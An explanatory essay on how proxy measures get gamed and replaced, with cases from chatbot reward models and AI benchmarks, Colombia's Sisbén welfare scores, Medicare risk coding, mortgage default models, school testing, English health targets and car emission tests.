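Laboratory studies can compare replacing a metric with keeping it, but commercial systems show whether developers can keep replacing metrics over a long period. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta went through 15 versions of a chatbot between January 2024 and September 2025. The chatbot plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, the developers collected recent conversations, had annotators compare answers, trained reward models on the results, and used those models to train the next version.

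The developers took several precautions against capture. They discarded pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to score long or cheerful answers higher. They used one type of reward model to guide the training, and both that type and a second one to evaluate the result. Before relying on a new version, they gave it to a random group of users for a week and compared that group's behaviour with that of users who had the existing version.

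Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in these trials, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. This is good evidence that an operator can revise a proxy many times over nearly two years and still make progress. It is weaker evidence that the revisions caused that progress, because Meta also changed its data and methods, and Nie and colleagues don't report a comparison with a version trained on an old reward model.

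Engagement was also the developers' stated goal, and a proxy tends to track a goal defined as something easy to measure. The week-long trials could show whether the reward model still predicted engagement, but not whether people who chatted for longer were better off.

### Three ways to wear out a benchmark

Reward models guide training. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions that let developers and buyers compare the finished products. A good result attracts customers and investors, so benchmarks are also targets. Developers replace them often, for various reasons.

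Some benchmarks run down in the way Meyer and Gupta described, because the models have improved. A group of language researchers introduced GLUE in 2018. About a year later they released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, because the best models had already overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE. By January 2021, models had passed the human score on SuperGLUE too.

A benchmark's questions can also leak from the internet into a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has memorized the answers. Or developers may test so many versions of a model on the same questions that they end up choosing one that suits those questions in particular.

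Errors in a benchmark's answer key are a separate problem. If 8 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score 92 per cent. Developers may mistake this for a limit of their models and keep trying to raise the score. A model that scores 97 per cent has probably seen the answer key, because it must have reproduced more than half of the wrong answers.

Harder questions help with the first cause, new questions of the same difficulty with the second, and corrections with the third. An operator who replaces the whole benchmark may fix the problem without learning which cause was responsible.

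New questions can also help show whether a benchmark has been captured. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet ones. The ranking of the programs was largely the same, though, and those that had gained most on the old images had also gained on the new. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that years of reuse had done little damage.

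This is among the best evidence that a target can remain useful despite heavy use. It also shows that a drop in scores after a replacement proves little by itself. A change in the ranking is more informative, especially if the programs that fall furthest are those whose developers had the most chance to see the old questions.

Leaks are a greater danger for language models, however, because they train on most of the internet, which image-recognition programs of that period did not. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark introduced in 2024, continually adds problems from programming contests and records when each was published, so an evaluator can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ends. Some models did much worse on the later problems, while others barely changed. This form of rotation takes little extra work and the supply of problems doesn't run out, because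 the contests would take place anyway, but few operators outside software have a similar source.

Even when the questions are new, picking the best-scoring of many versions of a model tends to inflate its score. Chatbot Arena ranked models by having members of the public ask their own questions and choose between two anonymous answers, so there was no answer key to leak. But *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores contain independent errors, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Collecting new votes on the chosen version, and ignoring the votes used to choose it, corrects this.

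Some critics think benchmarks have a more basic problem than worn-out questions. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco point out that the people who build AI systems and the people who test them work under the same competitive pressures. When a school teaches to the test, somebody has to study the test, design a new lesson and persuade the teachers to give it. Gasser and his colleagues argue that AI systems face no such obstacles, because benchmarks feed directly into what the model is trained to maximise. They would base oversight on learning and inquiry instead.

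Their description fits a benchmark that developers use in training better than one whose questions an independent body keeps secret and changes for each test. Open-ended inquiry would be harder to train for because nobody would know the questions in advance. It would also make it harder to compare models with each other or results across years, unless the investigators reused some questions, and developers would have the most reason to learn those.

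## Eligibility scores and payment formulas in administrative records

Governments keep a record of every score their formulas produce, often for millions of people over many years, a scale that no trial matches. The records rarely include what the score is meant to measure. For example, a government has no definitive measure of which families are really poor to check its scores against. Researchers therefore search the records for patterns that honest scoring would be unlikely to produce.

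### A cliff at 47 points

Colombia's Sisbén, a register of people who may qualify for social programmes, works much like the fictional welfare agency, except that a low score means poverty. Under the first version, interviewers asked about a family's home, utilities, schooling, members and income, and software turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 to 100. In towns, families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality did its own interviews and data processing.

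Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied what happened next, using records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

Their bunching test checks for an excess of people just on the favourable side of a threshold. Poverty does not change abruptly at 47 points, so without manipulation nearly as many people should score just above the threshold as just below it. The researcher counts how many people have each score in a given year, then fits one smooth curve to the counts up to the threshold and another to the counts above it, and measures the gap between the curves at the threshold. Repeating this for each year shows when the gap appeared.

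To compare municipalities, Camacho and Conover used a simpler measure:

D = (share of interviews up to 3 points below the threshold − share up to 3 points above it) / 3.

If 9 per cent of a town's interviews fall just below the threshold and 6 per cent just above it, D is 1 percentage point. A gap of that size could arise without any manipulation of scores if the town has more poor families than middle-income ones. A change in D is therefore more informative than its level.

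The gap at 47 points was indistinguishable from zero before 1998. It appeared in 1998, almost immediately after officials received the formula, and kept growing until 2003.

Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the excess of scores just below 47. They worked through the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula itself produces no jump there. Scores calculated from a 2003 national household survey showed no jump either, which counts against Colombia's severe 1999 recession as the cause. Nor had interviewers moved into poorer neighbourhoods over time, and such a move would have shifted the whole distribution without creating a sharp drop at one score.

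The records also helped show who was responsible. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, the new scores mostly matched the official ones and had the same jump at 47. In most places, then, the false information was in the answers and not just in the final score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. About 415,000 people in total had suspiciously similar answers. Some 97 per cent of them scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a national survey.

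Local politicians could have organised this more easily than individual families. In the six months before mayoral elections, the gap was larger where the previous election had been closer, and Camacho and Conover found no such relation at other times. They also found slightly smaller gaps in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, though they call this evidence only suggestive. Before 1998, politicians seem to have relied on holding more interviews. Many voters thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around elections. Once voters understood that they needed a low score, and officials knew how to produce one, changing the answers became more useful than holding more interviews. Because voters and officials learned these things at about the same time, the records can't fully separate the effect of releasing the formula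 from that of the growing demand for low scores.

In a rough calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that three million people had their scores changed over the decade, about a third of the number who should have qualified according to survey data. They put the cost at about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been poor families whom the formula had missed, in which case the cheating corrected an error.

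### Three new versions of Sisbén

Colombian law requires the national planning department (DNP) to set, every three years, the criteria for choosing beneficiaries, but the four versions of Sisbén came into use in 1995, 2005, 2011 and 2021. The table draws on Camacho and Conover's account of the second version and on the official case for the fourth, *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), by Colombia's council for economic and social policy (CONPES).

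| Version | What the score was meant to reflect | Changes that could make manipulation harder |
|---|---|---|
| I (1995) | Income | Standard national questionnaire and software |
| II (2005) | Living conditions | New questions, a secret formula, one national database and limits on interviews before some elections |
| III (2011) | Living conditions | No points for the official class of the neighbourhood; separate cut-offs for each programme |
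| IV (2021) | Income and living conditions | No local copies of the database; more checks against other government records |

Researchers measured manipulation again after the first replacement. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), in *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, found no sharp drop at the thresholds in the distribution of Sisbén II scores in Bogotá. They then matched households' answers to Sisbén interviewers in 2003 with answers to similar questions in a national survey of living standards. About 17 per cent of the households that received subsidised insurance had qualified by giving distorted answers. Families did not know the formula, but they could easily guess that reporting better housing would not help them.

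The estimates of a third and 17 per cent are not comparable, so they do not show that manipulation fell. Camacho and Conover's estimate covers cities across the country over a decade and compares altered scores with the number of people who should have qualified. Bottia and colleagues studied one city in one year and counted households that had received insurance. The two studies suggest that the new version changed who manipulated the scores. Politicians could no longer aim for a known score, while families continued to understate what they had. Better-off households gained more from doing so, which directed money away from the poor.

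Bottia and colleagues still consider the new version a clear improvement. Under the old score, fewer than 40 per cent of insured people nationally were in the two poorest levels, compared with more than 75 per cent in Bogotá under the new one. This compares a whole country with its capital and uses each score to judge its own accuracy. Checking both versions against the same income survey would have given stronger evidence for the replacement.

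Sisbén II gave points for the official class of a neighbourhood, and CONPES reports that people began asking interviewers to record a lower class than the real one. The single national database made this easy to spot, but no controls were in place to stop it. DNP dropped the item from Sisbén III, but other items became targets. One family that had been living in a house reported in January that it now lived in a single room, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1 with no other changes. In another household, a member who had completed secondary school later claimed to have only primary education. This and an increase in household size cut the score from 13.7 to 1.9.

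One type of dwelling made up no more than 7 per cent of homes in national surveys but between 24 and 43 per cent in the register, depending on the area. The difference can't be explained by the register covering poorer people than the surveys do, because about three-quarters of Colombians were on it. Even if it had included every household in that type of home, they would have made up only about 9 per cent of the register.

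Secrecy seems to have failed partly because municipalities could calculate a provisional score before DNP published the official one. Local staff and residents could therefore try different answers and see which ones lowered the score, without knowing the weights. The official document gives the weights of all 27 variables in Sisbén III, but identifies the variables only by labels such as "Health 1" and "Education 2". Eight of the variables made up half of the score, so anyone who identified those eight would know what determined that half.

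Besides gaming, another reason to replace Sisbén III was that its weights were out of date. They came from a 2005 census, and the country had changed since then. DNP also applied the formula to answers from a national survey that does not decide anyone's benefits, and the share of people with low incomes whom it excluded rose from about 20 per cent in 2010 to 28.5 per cent in 2015. The Indonesian experiment showed that people may lie in such surveys too, but the old weights are the more obvious cause of the increase. Stricter checks on lying would not have corrected them.

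Sisbén IV estimates each household's capacity to earn, using separate models for urban and rural areas in each department. DNP fitted these models to a continuous household survey, so it can update the weights without waiting for another census. Municipalities no longer keep databases that let them preview scores. By August 2016, according to DNP (2016), checks against two other databases had found 384,000 inconsistent cases, and DNP planned to use 24 databases in future. Those cases are only about 1 per cent of the people registered. Such checks can reveal that a household member has died or has a salary on which social security is paid, but not whether the household owns a fridge or earns cash.

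There seems to be no comparable estimate of manipulation for Sisbén IV. It is also difficult to compare with the previous version because it places households in lettered groups, from A (extreme poverty) to D (neither poor nor vulnerable), instead of giving them a score out of 100. Cúcuta's city government tells residents that it is a mistake to compare the old scores with the new groups (Alcaldía de Cúcuta, 2025). CONPES planned to calculate updated Sisbén III scores from the new interviews, which would show how the two formulas rank the same households. But because both rankings would use the same answers, they would not show whether households lie less under the new formula.

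### Paying for diagnoses

Researchers knew to look for manipulation around Sisbén's threshold, but the formula that the United States uses to pay private health plans has no such threshold. Older Americans can choose between traditional Medicare, in which the government mostly pays doctors for each service, and a private plan under Medicare Advantage, in which it pays an insurer a set amount for each member. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit from attracting healthy people. Medicare therefore calculates a risk score from each member's recorded diagnoses and pays more for those with higher scores. NBER's *Upcoding*, a plain-language summary, explains that these payments were meant to stop insurers from picking the healthiest customers but may also encourage them to have doctors overstate diagnoses.

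Every relevant diagnosis raises the payment, so cases would not bunch at any one score. Researchers also cannot simply compare scores in private plans with scores in traditional Medicare, because healthier people may prefer one or the other. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided this problem by studying how average scores changed in local markets as private plans gained members.

Suppose the older people in a county have an average risk score of 1 when doctors record diagnoses as they do in traditional Medicare, and private plans add 0.1 to each member's score. The county's average is 1.02 if 20 per cent of people are in private plans, and 1.04 if that share rises to 40 per cent. Dividing the increase of 0.02 by the 20-point change in the share recovers the 0.1 that the plans added. It doesn't matter whether the people who switched were healthy or sick, because the county's population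 is the same before and after. The method assumes that people's health did not get worse in the places where private plans grew fastest.

Geruso and Layton estimate that people in private plans have risk scores between 6 and 16 per cent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015) attributes the top of the range to insurers owned by physicians, which have the closest ties to doctors. This makes sense because an insurer has to persuade the doctors who write the diagnoses.

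Congress had expected private plans to code more heavily than traditional Medicare, and a law signed in 2006 required Medicare to adjust for the difference. Since 2010, Medicare has cut the risk scores of all private plans by a flat percentage, which has been 5.9 per cent since 2018. This cut almost exactly cancels the gain for a plan that inflates its scores by 6 per cent. A plan that inflates them by 16 per cent still comes out about 9 per cent ahead, while one that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does loses 5.9 per cent. The adjustment recovers money but only slightly reduces what a plan gains from recording one more diagnosis.

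In 2015, Geruso recommended giving less weight in the formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. The Medicare agency did something similar in 2024, when it began to replace its V24 risk model with V28. V28 counts about 2,000 fewer diagnosis codes and leaves out some conditions that doctors have a lot of discretion in diagnosing, such as certain kinds of malnutrition. V24 paid nearly three times as much for diabetes with complications as for diabetes without them. V28 pays the same for both, so recording a complication no longer moves a patient into a better-paid diabetes category.

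Medicare phased V28 in over three years, giving it one-third of the weight in 2024 payments, two-thirds in 2025 and full weight in 2026. Ignoring other adjustments, a patient who scored 1.30 under the old model and 1.15 under V28 would have a blended score of 1.25 in the first year, 1.20 in the second and 1.15 in the third. The delay protects insurers from a sudden loss of income and gives them two years to learn the new model while some of the old diagnoses still raise payments through the old one.

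MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projected in March 2024 that heavier coding would raise the risk scores of private plans' members about 20 per cent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare that year. A year later, it projected a gap of about 16 per cent for 2025, which would still cost about $40 billion after the flat cut. The fall is consistent with V28 working, but these projections cover only the first two years of the change, when insurers had little experience with the new model, so they are weak evidence of how long the benefit will last.

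Insurers reply that more coding can reflect better detection. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to record every chronic illness, while a private plan that visits its members at home may find illnesses that others missed. Better detection may well explain many of the diagnoses, and Geruso and Layton's method can't distinguish thorough coding from dishonest coding.

Accurate diagnoses can also lead to overpayment. Suppose that doctors in traditional Medicare record diabetes in 10 of every 100 patients, and that these patients cost an average of $4,000 more than others. Medicare therefore pays $4,000 extra for each patient with the diagnosis. A private plan tests 100 similar patients and finds 15 with diabetes, including five mild cases that cost only $1,000 extra each. Medicare pays the plan an extra $60,000 for patients whose extra care costs $45,000. The five additional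 patients may benefit from being diagnosed, but the diagnosis has become a worse proxy for cost, because Medicare based the payment on traditional Medicare patients, whose doctors record only the more serious cases.

### Mortgages that looked equally safe

In American mortgage lending, a proxy could fail even when every recorded number was correct. A statistical default model uses information such as a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value to predict how likely the borrower is to stop paying. In the years before the financial crisis, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors through securitisation, which bundles loans into tradable securities. These investors relied on the reported information to judge the loans.

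A lender can also learn things about a borrower that it doesn't report, which economists call soft information. University of Michigan News' *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and upcoming large expenses as examples. A bank that keeps a loan will lose money if it ignores such warnings, but it has much less reason to look for them if it plans to sell the loan to an investor who can't see them.

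Suppose 100 loan applicants have the same credit score. Half have secure jobs and a 5 per cent risk of default, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 25 per cent risk. A bank that keeps its loans lends only to the first half, so a default model fitted to its records predicts a 5 per cent risk for this score. A bank that sells its loans accepts all 100, and 15 per cent of them default. The model still predicts 5 per cent, although no applicant has lied and no credit score has changed.

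Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, looked for this pattern in securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation increased, lenders came to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors. An interest rate reflects a lender's judgement of a borrower's risk, so it should predict default less well if the lender stops using soft information, which is not reported to investors. They found that interest rates did become worse predictors of default. A model fitted to loans from a period of low securitisation later predicted too few defaults, particularly among the borrowers for whom soft information was most valuable.

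That last result is the best evidence that lenders' incentives were part of the cause. Falling house prices could also have made the model too optimistic, but they would not obviously have produced the largest errors among those borrowers. The change in incentives can't fully explain such failures, though, because mortgage models have also failed in a period when private firms securitised hardly any loans.

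Refitting the model to recent loans would have raised its predictions to 15 per cent in the example, which is correct on average. But it would not have helped investors tell secure borrowers from insecure ones, because lenders no longer passed on or even collected the information that distinguished them. A better replacement would have had to add new information or change the lenders' incentives. Since 2014, American rules have required most mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can repay, using verified information such as income and employment. Lenders therefore have to collect some of the information they had stopped collecting.

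### What prompted each replacement

| | Sisbén I | Medicare's V24 model | Subprime default models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the change | Outdated records and signs of manipulation | Outdated data and years of evidence on heavy coding | Mass defaults from 2007 |
| How long it took | About 7 years from the first cliff to the use of Sisbén II | 9 years from Geruso's advice to the first use of V28 | About 7 years from the crisis to the new lending rules |
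| Who could have foreseen the problem | The department that gave officials the formula | Congress, which ordered an adjustment in 2006 | Lenders who had stopped collecting soft information |
| Main cost of replacement | New interviews across the country | Lower payments and new coding work for insurers | Slower and more expensive lending |

In all three cases, somebody could have expected the problem years before anyone replaced the formula. Often, the people who knew the most about it had little reason to act. A mayor whose party gained votes from low scores would not report them, and a lender that could sell a bad loan had no interest in improving the investors' model. In Medicare, by contrast, the government was paying the excess itself and had known of the danger from early on. It still took longer than Colombia to replace its formula, even though it already received the diagnoses it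 needed and did not have to interview anyone.

The cost of replacement explains little of the delay in Colombia either. Bottia and colleagues put the public money for the Sisbén II interviews in 2003 at about 20 billion pesos. At the 2008 premium, this would have bought a year of subsidised insurance for about 83,000 people, far fewer than the three million whose scores somebody had changed. CONPES budgeted more for Sisbén IV, about 133 billion pesos, or roughly 3,700 pesos (a little over a dollar) for each person on the register. It expected the interviews to take from 2017 to 2019, but the slides in DNP (2021) show them continuing into 2020, and the new version came into force in March 2021. An agency that needs four years to replace a list can't meet a legal requirement to replace it every three.

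### Gaming that leaves no bunching

People can bunch at a threshold only if they know roughly where they stand and can control how far they move. If the welfare agency keeps its formula secret, a family that wants the grant will hide everything it can, but it can't predict its score. When many families do this, the whole distribution shifts towards poverty, just as it would after a bad harvest. The absence of a cliff in Sisbén II is therefore weak evidence of how many families were lying. Sisbén III made bunching even less likely because it served about 20 programmes with different cut-offs, mostly between 23 and 62 points, so a family that wanted several benefits had a reason to get its score as low as possible.

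Even people who know the formula may falsify scores far from the threshold. The 45,000 Colombians with a score of 31 were well below the threshold of 47, so they would have added nothing to the cliff there. Camacho and Conover found them only because whoever invented their answers had not varied them. A more careful official could have copied the answers of real poor families, and neither test would have detected the fraud.

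Researchers need information from outside the scoring system to find gaming of this kind. Bottia and colleagues used a separate survey, and Geruso and Layton used differences between local markets. Mortgage researchers could measure the goal itself, because loan records eventually show whether borrowers repaid or defaulted. But these outcomes take years to appear, and a welfare agency never receives comparable records of which families were really poor.

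Records can give a misleading picture even if every answer was true when given. Bottia and colleagues explain that under the first Sisbén, families that became poorer asked for a new interview, while those that became better off did not report the change. The register therefore seemed to show the population getting poorer. By 2016, 74 per cent of the people in Sisbén III still had information from 2009 to 2011.

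Records are least useful for detecting changes in how people live. In focus groups for the evaluation of Sisbén III, people said they believed that getting a job or owning durable goods would raise their score and end their benefits. If somebody turns down a job for that reason, the interviewer will correctly record a low household income, but the record won't show why it is low.

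## Two measures of one goal: schools, hospitals and cars

With an audit measure, researchers can detect gaming that leaves no trace in administrative records. Welfare agencies rarely collect one, but school systems, health services and car regulators have, some for more than twenty years. Few of the proxies in these fields feed automated decisions, but the fields have the longest records of proxies diverging from their goals and of what happened when somebody replaced them.

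### Reading the gap

Suppose a state rewards schools for scores on its own test, and a national agency also tests a sample of the state's pupils, with no consequences for anyone. The average scores are

S = L + I + s and A = L + a,

where S is the score on the state test and A the score on the audit test. L is what pupils have learnt, I is inflation (whatever gaming adds to the score), and s and a are constants that allow for one test being easier than the other.

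In any one year the gap between the scores is I + (s − a), so a large gap may only mean that the state's test is easy. Comparing two years cancels the constants s and a, so any growth in the gap is growth in inflation. If the state score rises by 0.5 standard deviations and the audit score by 0.2, gaming accounts for 0.3 of the state score's rise of 0.5, and only 40 per cent of the improvement is real.

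Both tests must cover the same learning for this to work. If the state's test follows the local curriculum more closely, pupils may have learnt things that the national test leaves out, and the gap will overstate inflation. Pupils also tend to try less hard on a test that doesn't count, which distorts the comparison only if their effort changes from year to year. If teachers start to prepare pupils for the audit test as well, the gap will understate inflation. The comparison also misses any inflation that happened before it began.

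Trying out a test before launch cannot replace an audit measure. A chapter on accountability in *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test designers, credits Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that a test's good record when nothing depended on the results cannot justify using it to hold schools accountable.

### State tests and the national test

American researchers have had a suitable audit test for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is given to samples of pupils in each state, and schools are neither rewarded nor penalised for the results. In the 1990s Kentucky introduced its own test, KIRIS, with rewards and penalties for schools, and scores rose quickly. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the rise was real learning. Fourth-graders'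 reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 77th percentile. Their NAEP reading scores did not rise. In maths, NAEP scores improved, but the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times as large.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues made the same comparison for Texas, where scores on the state test had risen extraordinarily. Texan fourth-graders had improved more on the NAEP maths test than pupils nationally, but less than they had on the state test. Eighth-graders had not improved more than pupils nationally. The results of the two tests differed most on race. The gap in average scores between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils was shrinking fast on the state test, but on NAEP it was much larger and growing slightly. An easy test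 can show some narrowing without any gaming, because pupils who already score near full marks have little room to improve. Even so, an official who relied on the state test would have been badly wrong about whether Texas was closing the gap.

The paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, the paper seemed to contradict another team at the same research organisation, which had praised the state's progress on NAEP. The two findings are more compatible than they appeared in the headlines, since pupils can learn more than before while the state's own test exaggerates their gains.

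An older study comes closer to testing replacement. In 1991, Koretz, Robert Linn and two colleagues reported on a large school district that had switched from one commercial test to another. Third-graders' average maths score fell by about half a school year when the district introduced the new test, and returned to its old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when that test counted.

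Pupils apparently knew about the same amount of maths throughout, and teachers took no more than four years to learn the new test. Meanwhile, the retired test became accurate again because nobody was preparing pupils for it. A district with two good tests might therefore alternate between them, though results from one district in one subject are weak evidence for doing so.

### Audit questions inside the test

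Many subjects and grades have no separate audit test, and where one exists, pupils may not take it seriously. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, propose putting audit questions inside the high-stakes test itself, so that pupils have the same reason to try on both kinds of question.

Large testing programmes already have most of what this requires. They change many of their questions every year but keep a few, called anchor items, to compare one year's pupils with the next. If this year's pupils do better on the anchors, the testing body concludes that they know more. But teachers who have studied past papers can prepare pupils for the anchors, or for very similar questions, which inflates scores across the whole scale. An audit item tests the same content in a form that hasn't appeared before. If every past paper has shown a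 rectangle with both sides labelled and asked for its area, an audit item might show a rectangle on squared paper.

Suppose pupils across the state answer 75 per cent of the familiar questions and 70 per cent of the audit items correctly. The five-point difference may only mean that the audit items are harder. But if one school's pupils score 80 per cent on the familiar questions and 62 per cent on the audit items, its teachers have probably coached them. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that fit audit items into the existing system of anchors.

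Their proposal is also a partial rotation, because some of the test is new each time. Teachers who expect unfamiliar questions have less reason to drill familiar ones, which may also have helped in the Indian trial of teacher bonuses. The testing body has to keep writing new audit items, because revision guides will include the old ones by the following year.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on maths tests in three grades where earlier research had found score inflation. The audit items worked as expected in many cases, despite severe biases that made inflation harder to find. These trials are good evidence that the method can detect coaching, but they did not test whether it discourages coaching.

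### Targets and terror in English health care

In 2001 the British government began to give English health organisations an annual star rating that combined about 50 kinds of target. The government published the ratings, and managers with poor ones could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt star ratings, so they provide a comparison.

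The reported improvements were large. By the end of March 2003, almost no patient in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, yet some managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. The measure and the threshold stayed the same, but once the target counted heavily towards the star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year.

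Some of this improvement was false. Where ambulance staff recorded times honestly, the number of responses fell unevenly as response times lengthened. Inspectors found evidence in about a third of services that staff had "corrected" the times, in some cases leaving a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. The share of calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent across services, which evidently applied the definition differently.

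Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some kept patients queueing in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of unmeasured work, which did not require anyone to falsify records.

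A survey of patients served as an audit measure for emergency waits. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77 per cent of the patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misjudge their wait or start counting at a different moment from the hospital, but these differences are probably much the same every year. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so the eight-point rise is fair evidence that waits did get shorter, even though the official figures overstated how short they were.

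Nobody audited the data systematically. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and say that most evidence of gaming was found by chance. They suspect that the government preferred not to check, because it wanted the reported successes as much as the hospitals did. A 2002 spot check of 41 hospital trusts found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts and deliberate misreporting at three.

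### Making targets less predictable

Besides a proper audit, Bevan and Hood recommend making it harder to predict what the government will measure. They want targets to be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time", and compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on.

Such uncertainty would defeat some of the tricks that English hospitals used. A hospital can't bring in extra staff for measurement week if it doesn't know which week that is. But the uncertainty would do little to stop clerks from altering ambulance times, because they can do that all year round, and only someone who compares the times with independent records will notice. Bevan and Hood report no trial of their proposal, and they expect it to reduce gaming rather than end it.

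Bevan and Hood also describe a problem with replacing targets too mechanically. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who did very well faced a harder target the next year. They quote an economist's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". An operator who revises a threshold whenever people beat it likewise gives them a reason to hide how well they could do.

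An audit measure can also stop working once the people it monitors know about it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied afterwards to the data, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood point out that he seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known the threshold for an investigation, he would probably have stayed below it. The data were reliable because he did not know that anyone would use them to monitor him.

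### The four-hour target and fewer deaths

A later study, NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, found that the target for emergency departments saved lives, although hospitals had visibly changed their behaviour to meet it. From 2004, English hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, which the government later lowered to 95 per cent. Hospitals that missed the target faced financial penalties, and their managers could be fired.

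In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) looked for an excess of patients leaving just before four hours, using a bunching test like the one for Colombia's welfare scores. In outline, they used patients well outside the range of waits affected by the limit to predict waits and death rates for that whole range, so it doesn't matter who moved from one side of the limit to the other. Comparing patients who left just before four hours with those who left just after would be misleading, because doctors choose whom to hurry.

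The target cut the time that affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more people, presumably because admitting a doubtful case is quicker than working out whether the patient needs to stay. Mortality fell by 14 per cent.

The extra treatment, rather than the shorter wait, might have saved these patients. In VoxEU, the researchers report that the groups whose waits fell most also had the largest reductions in mortality, whereas groups with larger increases in admissions did not. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't causal, but it fits a study of more than five million English patients, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*. That study found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving. It is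 also observational, and hospitals with long delays may have other problems.

Bevan and Hood's findings are compatible with these results. A spike just before a limit shows that people responded to the limit, but not how. It can come from a clerk changing a recorded ambulance response time from nine minutes to eight, which helps nobody, or from a doctor seeing a patient at 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 4 hours 20, which shortens the patient's wait by half an hour. Delay appears to be one of the causes of death in emergency departments, so staff who shortened waits to protect their rating also served the goal. If some hospitals falsified their times, the true reduction in waiting was smaller than 21 minutes, but the fall in deaths would still be real, because emergency staff could not falsify a death as they could a waiting time.

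The studies also judged the targets by different outcomes. Preventing deaths among emergency patients is part of a health service's purpose, but counting those deaths does not capture the sight that eye patients lost in another department. A target can improve the service it covers while making other services worse, and an audit measure confined to the same patients will not detect that harm.

### Laboratory emissions and road emissions

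Since 2009 the European Union has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) that each manufacturer's new cars may emit. The limit applies to the result of a laboratory test required before a model goes on sale. The goal is to cut emissions on the road. Fuel use is a convenient audit measure for this, because a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2 wherever the car burns it. A car that uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres therefore emits about 137 grams per kilometre. If its official figure is 120 grams, its road emissions are 14 per cent higher than that figure.

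In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) calculated such gaps for about 300,000 cars whose owners record their fuel and mileage on the German website Spritmonitor. Under the old laboratory test, the NEDC, the average gap grew from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. Manufacturers could produce much of this gap legally. For example, they could test a car with a fully charged battery, and the test's long standstills exaggerated the savings from engines that switch off when the car stops.

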